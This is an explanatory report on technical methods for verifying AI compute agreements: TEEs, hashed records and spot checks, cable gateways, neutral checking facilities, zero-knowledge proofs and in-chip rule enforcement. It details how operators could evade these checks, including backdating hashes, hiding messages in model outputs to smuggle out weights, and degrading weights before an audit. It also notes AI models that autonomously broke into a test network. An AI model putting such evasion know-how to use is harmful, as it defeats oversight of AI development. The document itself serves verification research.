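Physical and software attacks have broken TEEs in commercial use. The Hacker News covered some of these attacks in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) and *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). One of the attacks it covered allowed attackers to forge attestation reports.

Nvidia's guarantee for its GPUs excludes sophisticated physical attacks like those mentioned earlier, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles are more reassuring to a hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company than to an arms-control inspector, because a government that owns 100,000 chips can ruin many of them while its laboratories learn how to extract a key.

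The guarantees also exclude availability, so the operator can always switch the machine off or block its reports. A customer then loses only service, but a regulator has to decide whether a fault or a violation caused the missing report. Bartock and colleagues add the condition that the protection applies to a "patched, attested platform".

### AI systems that find the flaws

Attackers used to need rare skills to break a well-defended computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, although the designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active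 defenders. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

The institute tested a network rather than a TEE, but AI systems are also finding flaws in the software that starts a machine. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), models at the two companies independently found a critical error in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. In Google's laboratory test, a machine loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should have blocked it, was still on. The error dated from 2008, and the code containing it had lacked a designated maintainer since 2023.

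This flaw does not by itself defeat a TEE, because designers assume the operator may control the machine's firmware. But TEEs also have complex firmware, and outside reviewers cannot inspect much of it. A regulator who certifies a TEE today has to expect that within a few years many more people with far less training will be able to search it for errors.

AI can also help fix flaws. Anthropic's model wrote a fix for the EDK II flaw, along with tests. Gloria Z expects AI both to raise the standard that TEEs must meet and to speed up the work of meeting it. But Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use.

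During such a delay, a verifier can see from the firmware version in each report which machines are still vulnerable. It can reject their reports, which may disqualify thousands of honest operators, or accept them and risk forgeries. An update can't repair a flaw in the chip's fixed circuits. Reports from before the discovery are also in doubt, because someone may have secretly known about the flaw earlier. Rival governments therefore have good reason to want evidence that doesn't require them to trust the same processor, such as hashed records of the work that inspectors can recompute on their own machines.

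## Hashed records and spot checks at data centres

Inspectors who don't trust a data centre's processors can check its records by repeating some of the work on other machines. The method has four steps:

1. The operator declares what its chips did and keeps a full record of the code, model, data and results.
2. While the work is going on, the verifier receives hashes of these records, which fix their content.
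3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching records to a computing facility that both sides trust. The facility hashes them again, reruns the work, and reports only whether the results match and comply with the rules.

The verifier never sees the records themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, three of which include such reruns.

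### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early system of hashed records and spot checks for AI training. The system adapts proof of learning, a technique that lets developers prove a model is theirs by showing how they trained it.

In Shavit's design, the firmware on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The timing is random so that the operator can't load a harmless model just before each copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location, to read the hashes and look for physical tampering.

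For each hash, the operator must produce a transcript of the training run that led to those weights. The transcript contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The trusted facility starts from the first checkpoint in a pair, trains on the recorded data and compares its result with the second:

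distance between recorded weights and rerun weights < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small differences between machines. Once the transcript passes, the facility can check whatever the rule covers, such as the total compute, the content of the training data or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. Shavit calculated that they would have to examine about 60 chips a year if the limit were 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 771 if it were 10²⁵, and 24,300 if it were 3 × 10²³. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

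For a worldwide limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would require roughly twice as many inspectors if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that, as dangerous models need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before other controls do.

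An operator could also forge a transcript, for example by claiming that the weights on an inspected chip were the random starting weights of a new run. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from weights that a known formula generates from a short number, so that the facility can regenerate them. This also stops an operator from passing off one long run as several short ones. In addition, the operator could hash its data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the chip will later record. But hashing data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

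Researchers had already defeated early versions of proof of learning, and Shavit left a forgery-resistant version as an open problem. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) still listed tests for forged code and data among the unsolved challenges.

### How many records to check

Later designs sample records of work instead of chips. The formula for random chip returns also applies here, with p as the share of records that are false and k as the number of random checks:

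chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 percent of records are false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one. That chance is almost the same whether there are a million records or a trillion. If a smaller share of records is false, it takes more checks to have the same chance of finding one.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
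|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 320 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 32,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

If every record covers the same amount of computing, falsifying 0.1 percent of the records at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would hide the work of 100 GPUs, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months, as calculated earlier. But a verifier who made 3,200 checks every month would almost certainly find a false record in that time. Using ten GPUs instead of 100 would make each month's checks less likely to succeed, but the run would take ten times as long and face ten times as many checks. Stretching out the run therefore barely improves the cheater's odds, as Shavit also found for chip inspections, though it does delay discovery, perhaps by years.

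The arithmetic holds only if the operator commits to its records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will pick. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), on auditing secret AI tests, points out that a cheater can backdate a hash after the draw, or register several versions of the data and later show only the best. In its system, several independent servers record when each hash arrived, and a group generates the random numbers so that no single member can predict or control them. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, chooses which stretches of training to rerun by combining the operator's hashes with a random number published only after the operator has submitted those hashes.

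### Tapping the cables

Shavit's design depends on firmware inside the chip, which a government with a good laboratory might alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes recording the traffic on the cables instead. A gateway device on every link between the data centre and the outside world would hash the content of every message in both directions and send the hashes to the verifier.

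Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). The model gives one user a 120-token answer and the next user a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator must bring both users' prompts and answers to the checking facility, which reruns the model and must reproduce the same 150 packets.

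The operator needs to know that the gateway isn't secretly sending customers' messages to the verifier. The design therefore puts a passive optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes. The splitter divides the light between two outputs, so the operator receives a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is being sent. Small variations in timing could still carry a message, so a device that the operator controls releases the hashes at regular intervals. The verifier monitors that device's output through another splitter to check that the device hasn't altered the hashes.

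The verifier has a similar worry about the operator, because every internet packet contains fields that the sender can fill with arbitrary numbers. Choosing port number 5000 or 5001 for a connection, for instance, sends one bit. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore generate them together. Each side picks a number and commits to it, much as with a hash. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them:

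shared number = operator's number XOR verifier's number

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. Splitters then let both sides check that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

Each side relies on its own equipment and can see what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides do not need a processor that both trust. This avoids the problem that neither government can fully inspect an advanced chip made by the other's suppliers.

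A verifier could guess very short hashed messages that contained no unpredictable data, as with the yes-or-no answers mentioned earlier, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

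They also estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second. In the worst case, where every token travels separately with about 200 bytes of packaging, the operator would keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year and the verifier would keep 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient packaging and larger groups of packets could shrink both storage totals a hundredfold or more.

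The harm to users' privacy could be more serious. To answer a challenge, the operator must keep everyone's conversations for as long as the agreement requires, and hackers and courts would know the archive exists. This requirement also conflicts with the private AI services described earlier, whose operators cannot read conversations. A shorter storage period would reduce this risk but leave inspectors less time to ask questions.

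The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre can carry roughly 2,600 times as much. The researchers want security specialists to attack the whole system before anyone relies on it.

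### A data centre that both sides verify

Reruns need a place where the operator's secrets are safe and the verifier can trust the result. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre under neutral control, preferably in a country not closely allied with either side. An international institution or a third state could run it. Both sides would inspect the building and hardware, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed.

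Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would watch for tampering without recording the computations. All communications would pass through a controlled boundary, and each side would review the other's code before it ran. The verifier could keep its test questions secret so operators could not prepare for them. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) would keep both sides' data hidden during the check, and the facility would delete the operator's data afterwards.

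Software may not settle every case, so the report considers letting human assessors look at selected data and send out one bit per judgement. It suggests they could signal the verdict with a flag visible from far outside. Because nobody can wipe the assessors' memories, in extreme cases they might have to live cut off from most of society for years, which the report calls unworkable in most situations.

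This arrangement spreads control better than a national inspectorate would. The operator keeps its own chips, and having several checking facilities in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening to shut the system down. Harack and colleagues suggest that a domestic regulator could use the same approach, with industry and civil-society groups verifying that the facility cannot expose private or business data.

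Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that needs no neutral host. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the computers in an inner room. The operator would control the space around it, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out.

A rerun is most accurate on the same kind of chip that did the original work, but a government might have hidden a backdoor in chips from its own suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest converting some of the code to run on the verifier's chips and comparing the results. Imitating the operator's chips in software would also work, but one expert told them that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing and be practical only for very small tests.

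Harack and colleagues think construction of the facility could start immediately and checks on data-centre computing could be possible within a few years of serious effort. They say the main technical barriers are "security issues with no publicly-known robust solutions", which joint verification makes harder to solve. They consider the facility's feasibility a major question for the future of AI verification.

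### Reruns that don't match exactly

Two runs of the same program can give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated. Chips round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. These differences grow during training, and when a language model generates text, they occasionally change which word comes next.

The verifier therefore has to accept small deviations. If the tolerance is too strict, the verifier will accuse honest operators, and if it is too loose, the verifier will miss cheating. Checking more records doesn't solve this, as the title of *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) indicates. Suppose that 0.1 percent of records are false. If reruns detected every false record they checked, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the operator. If they detected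 only one in ten, the chance would fall to 27 percent. If reruns also rejected one honest record in 1,000, the same checks would produce about three false accusations. Both sides must also agree on the tolerance before the work starts, or the operator could choose one that suits its results.

Engineers can remove much of the variation. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes one of its large models fully repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. For exact reruns, operators would have to record all these details, including which users' requests a chip processed together.

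### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

The gateway hashes everything that leaves the data centre, but it cannot detect a message hidden in an ordinary-looking answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a dishonest operator can steer those choices to encode a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) shows that reruns can limit how much information an operator hides this way, because the facility can repeat the random choices and check whether the results are consistent with the original answer.

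Using that work, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer, but it shows why exact reruns matter. An operator could also fake a chip failure and encode a message in the moment when an answer breaks off. That would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little for a model but enough for a short result from a secret calculation.

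The gateway also doesn't stop forbidden work inside the building. A government could train a model there and keep it inside until ready to abandon the agreement. Spot checks make this harder because the declared work should leave little spare capacity, but confirming that requires a separate estimate of how busy the chips were. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend also tapping the links between machines inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all communication between chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster.

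### Physical access and theft

This method works only if data can't leave the building except through the gateway. An operator who controls the building might send signals by radio, through the power lines or through changes in heat. Staff could carry out a storage device or install an extra cable. Inspectors would have to search the building first and then monitor it continuously.

Routine repairs add to the difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience of training Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 unexpected failures a day. Not every failure requires a new part, but Harack and colleagues warn that replacing hardware without an inspector present would put the verification at risk. At a large site, inspectors might have to be there almost constantly.

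The checking facility would be an attractive target for theft. Spot checks limit how many conversations enter it, but rerunning even one answer requires the complete model. A facility that served several companies or countries would regularly hold some of the world's most valuable models, along with the verifiers' secret tests. Deleting everything after each check would not stop a thief who had already broken in. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and AI systems have since become far better at breaking into networks.

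Disconnecting the facility from all outside networks would block most remote attacks. But the two sides would then struggle to monitor it remotely, and would have to deliver encrypted data and the decryption keys separately by hand. The host country could also seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data, which would protect the secrets but also let either side halt the checks at any time.

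## Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could keep its model and its users' conversations on its own systems instead of bringing them to a shared checking facility. It would send the verifier a file that reveals only that it followed the rule. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for years.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Before a state dismantles warheads under a treaty, inspectors need to confirm that the warheads are genuine. The information barriers mentioned earlier are sealed devices that measure each warhead and show inspectors only a yes or a no. Both sides have to trust the device's electronics, much as they would trust a TEE.

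Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory developed a method that avoids recording a warhead's design. According to the overview *ZKPs* (2020), the host country first exposes two films with the negative image of a warhead and seals each in a box. Radiation then passes through the two objects being compared and into the boxes behind them. A genuine warhead adds its positive image to the negative, leaving the film an even grey, while any other object leaves a pattern.

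The host might try to pass off a dummy by preparing one film to match it. If the inspectors toss a coin to decide which film goes behind which object, they have a 50 percent chance of exposing the trick each time:

chance that a dummy passes n rounds = (1/2)ⁿ

After 20 rounds, the chance is about one in a million.

The Princeton system described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) has worked in laboratory experiments. Evidence for later versions comes partly or wholly from simulation. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated neutrons passing through a hollow sphere of fissile material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) measured a real neutron beam for five minutes, then simulated what it would reveal about a weapon's core. None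 of the three studies used a real warhead, and the 2017 study left open how much small differences between genuine warheads would disrupt the comparison.

The analogy with AI fails because inspectors need to verify a training run, which is a past event, rather than an object like a warhead. They can put a warhead in front of a detector and compare it with another of the same type. But they cannot tell from a model's weights how much compute was used to train it, and they have no reference model to compare the weights with. A proof for AI therefore has to show that a long series of calculations took place as the operator describes.

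### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Anna is right every time. If they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is confident that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned what colour either ball is.

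The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether the verifier could have written a realistic record of the exchange without the prover. Ben could have, because he knows when he swapped the balls and can fill in the correct answers himself. Anna's answers therefore give him no information beyond the truth of her claim.

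For an AI example, suppose a company promises to train a model with at most 10²⁵ FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe how it could prove that it kept the promise. Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers its training procedure, its dataset, the starting weights and the limit. The proof for each training step then updates a running total and checks it:

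total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

total after step t ≤ 10²⁵

If each step takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, the total reaches the limit after a million steps, and the company cannot produce a valid proof for the next one. A company that stays under the limit can always produce its proofs. The regulator doesn't see the data or the weights, though it could work out how many layers the model has and roughly how big it is.

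### How a proof checks a calculation

A regulator could not check trillions of multiplications one at a time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three techniques that make checking them manageable.

The first is a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the contents of a large table of numbers. The prover can later reveal selected values and show that they match the commitment.

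Another technique, the sumcheck protocol, verifies matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Each number in the product of two matrices A and B is a long sum:

C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + A[i, 2] × B[2, j] + …

The prover claims a value for the sum, and the verifier sends a series of random numbers. Each one halves the remaining problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, after which the verifier has a single value to check. A prover who gave a false sum would have to keep its later answers consistent with random numbers it could not predict. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws these numbers from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so the prover has almost no chance of guessing them.

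Some functions in a neural network are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

The regulator does not need to be online for any of this. The prover can generate the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, which prevents it from choosing convenient ones. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

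### Inference, training steps and finished models

A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. It can reveal when a company advertises one model but runs a cheaper one, but it does not show how the model was trained.

A proof of training covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, which proves each training step of a small image-recognition network. Liao and colleagues' system, later renamed VeriLoRA, handles much larger language models, but only for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate for the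 whole run.

These proofs can still reveal information a company considers secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoids this by treating the procedure as a private input.

An audit can test a finished model without verifying how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT*, published by Liang, Guo and colleagues in October 2026, the developer commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves what the model scored. The developer must commit first because it could otherwise train the model on the questions. The auditor might measure how well the model predicts text, or test whether it refuses dangerous requests or has memorised a particular document.

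Such an audit could help with the limits based on pretraining loss that AI companies have begun to discuss, because an outsider could confirm a model's loss without access to its weights. But a developer who wanted to appear further behind could damage the weights slightly before committing to them, and the proof would correctly certify the worse loss. The audit also doesn't reveal how much compute the developer used.

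| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Inference on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Under 0.2 MB |
| DeepProve (2026) | Inference for a whole generated text | 270 million | 1 minute per 86 tokens | 13–18 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Inference | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens | 5–8 MB |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB |
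| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | A LoRA run | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for the run |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | 18–21 MB for models of 1.1–1.5 billion |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues also estimated their time by measuring the main operations separately on artificial data and adding up the results, rather than timing a complete proof. At their rate, auditing a million tokens would take one Nvidia A100 about three days, which a regulator could easily tolerate for a model of that size.

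Proving a whole training run is much harder. If every VeriLoRA step needs fresh commitments, proving a small fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps, with one example per step, would take more than nine days on one A100. Frontier developers train far larger models on trillions of tokens and update all the weights.

### The cost compared with ordinary computing

Xia and colleagues ran several of these systems themselves and compared them with the same computations run without proofs. Proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Proving a LoRA step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it, and the ratio rose with the length of the text.

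If the lowest LoRA ratio applied to the $520 million training run priced earlier, the proof would cost $2.6 trillion. Baker and colleagues estimate a higher overhead for training, about 500,000 times, which would raise the cost to $260 trillion. No developer will pay either amount, so proving every operation of a frontier run is impractical with current methods.

AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits and must account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover works through about 2.9 terabytes of data. Specialised chips could help, but of 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all image-recognition models.

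Existing systems also convert the model to exact arithmetic before generating a proof. The proof then describes a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to verify what the chips did.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid both problems. When the auditor challenges a training step, the company would repeat it on its own chips. The proof would then confirm, in the chips' own number format, that a random sample of the results is correct and matches hashes from the original run. The researchers estimate this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to give identical results every time. The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

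Most of the saving comes from checking samples, so rare errors can go unnoticed, as they can in spot checks of hashed records. If one in 10,000 entries in a matrix is wrong, the proposed check of 4,605 random entries has a 63 percent chance of missing every error.

The design also needs a recording device on the cables between machines. Without one, a company could commit to consistent records of a run that never happened. The device requires some of the physical inspection that a purely mathematical proof would avoid.

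The researchers expect a usable prototype in about three years, but they list 13 unsolved problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters. Kaizen has done this for ten million parameters in exact arithmetic, so the researchers' claim that nobody has done it can hold only for the number formats that AI chips use. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Many leading models depend on at least one of these.

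*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a checking facility cut off from outside networks its tentative "plan A", with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" in case they mature. That order seems right for training given the evidence so far, but the proofs are much closer to being useful for auditing a finished model.

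### What the proof leaves out

A valid proof covers only the computation that the operator committed to. Suppose a company with 10,000 B200s uses 4,000 of them for a training run and proves that the run stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30 percent of peak speed, the other 6,000 chips could perform 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The company could break the limit with a second run on those chips, and the proof for the first run would still be valid.

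To rule this out, the operator has to account for all its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an operator could prove what each of its jobs did and then show that together they used the full capacity of its data centres:

FLOP in all proven jobs + idle capacity = total capacity of all chips

The operator can prove the first term from its records, but somebody else has to count the chips and establish how busy they were.

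This accounting would also be very expensive if it relied on zero-knowledge proofs alone, because the operator would have to prove its ordinary inference as well as its training. At the ratios above, it would need hundreds of chips to produce proofs for each chip that served customers. Commitments with random checks, or attested meters, are more realistic for most of the work.

A valid proof can also fail to show what the verifier wants to know. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses weights that reduce a large model to a much smaller calculation. The provider can then prove that it ran a model with the advertised number of parameters, although most of them do nothing. Software errors can also make a proof unreliable. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for one experiment, the code did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a prover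 could change them and still pass.

### When a check depends on the outside world

No training record can establish how many chips are in a building. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks that depend on such outside facts or on outside judgements. They call the source an oracle, which can be anything that answers questions during the check, such as a doctor or a laboratory.

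One of their examples is a company that wants to sell a drug candidate designed by AI. The buyer wants evidence that the molecule works, but its structure is a trade secret. The company's claim has this form:

there is a secret w for which Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

Here x is the list of claimed properties, w is the molecule, f is the laboratory, and D is the procedure that sends the molecule for testing and returns 1 if the results match the claim.

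Chiesa and colleagues proved that a verifier cannot always confirm such a claim without learning anything about the secret, even if it has much more time than the check itself takes. This holds even under a weaker privacy standard, which lets the verifier learn something about the secret as long as it cannot recover a complete secret that would pass the check.

The proof uses an imaginary table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. Each entry is a random pass or fail. The company claims that some molecule passes every test, and its secret is which one. With m tests and 2ᵐ molecules, the chance that no molecule passes them all is:

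(1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ) ≈ 37 percent

A cheating company could pick a molecule at random, claim that it passed every test, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would. The buyer would receive the same messages as if the molecule had really passed. The buyer could tell the difference only by having the molecule tested, which requires knowing what it is. A buyer who can reliably detect the fraud must therefore also learn the identity of an honest company's molecule.

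The theorem shows that some checks, though not necessarily all, cannot be both reliable and private. It assumes random test results, whereas real molecules with similar structures often behave alike. The researchers extended the result to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The theorem does not affect the proof that a committed run stayed under a compute limit, because the company's own records contain everything required for that proof.

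Having the oracle sign its answers avoids the problem. The laboratory would test the molecule once and sign a statement of what it tested and what it found. The company would keep the statement and give the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a statement with a valid signature and the right results. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for every check of this kind, assuming nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

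The same approach would suit a compute limit. Inspectors could sign their count of the chips and a sealed power meter could sign its readings. The operator could then prove that these agree with its declared work without showing the regulator any of the figures. But the inspectors would see the chips, just as the laboratory in the example sees the molecule. Signers have to be honest, keep their signing keys safe and keep what they have seen confidential, and the operator may not trust them to do so if they work for a rival government.

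## Updatable rule enforcement built into the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would put a small computer in a sealed unit beside each AI chip. The unit would check the chip's work against a rule, then report the result or block the work. The authorities could replace the rule after the chip is sold. An operator that wouldn't trust a rival government's inspectors with its secrets might trust such a computer if both sides had examined it.

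David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, developed the original FlexHEG concept and set it out with three colleagues in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a 2025 report for the British research agency ARIA. Some devices already enforce rules on their owners. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* mentions iPhones, which are designed to block apps from outside Apple's store, and Nvidia gaming chips that limit cryptocurrency mining. The manufacturer sets the rules on those devices, whereas governments could set the rules on a FlexHEG.

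### Inside the sealed unit

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour an "interlock", in which all data and instructions pass through a component that this processor can read. The processor could also recompute random samples of the AI chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to check the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

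An enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. A fine conductive mesh in its walls changes its electrical properties if someone drills through it, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If the sensors detect tampering, the unit erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses, discharging a capacitor or igniting a small reactive charge. The trigger would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

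Heat makes the enclosure hard to build. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a route for an attacker's tools. Designing the enclosure to open for repairs would weaken its seal, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips.

Units would encrypt the data they exchange. Petrie and Aarne estimate that on an H100 this would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network and 3 percent for the fast links between neighbouring chips. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take 11 percent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

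The guarantee processor's designers would publish its design, and inspectors would compare it with scans of randomly chosen units. This is easier than examining a whole GPU because the processor is much simpler and contains fewer trade secrets. A unit could also hold three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. Even so, a government that helped design the enclosure could leave a weakness that only its own laboratories knew how to exploit.

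### One rule from publication to enforcement

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. With compulsory updates, the rule would reach the chips as follows:

1. Programmers turn the rule into code, and the governments publish it. The required number of keyholders sign its hash.
2. Data-centre operators download the update, or carry it in on a disk if their chips are offline. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing it.
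3. Each chip needs a new licence from time to time, and the licence states the oldest version of the rules that it accepts. An operator who ignores the update can use the chip only until the current licence expires.
4. Before a training run, the operator switches the chips off and on to clear their memory, and each unit sets its count to zero.
5. During the run, each unit counts its chip's operations and attaches a record of the work so far to any data it sends.
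6. The units block any operation that would take the total above 10²⁶.

The record has to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each unit kept only one total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. Each unit therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip and changes an entry only when it receives a higher number:

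total = A's highest count + B's highest count = 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000

An entry takes about 30 bytes, so a record covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes.

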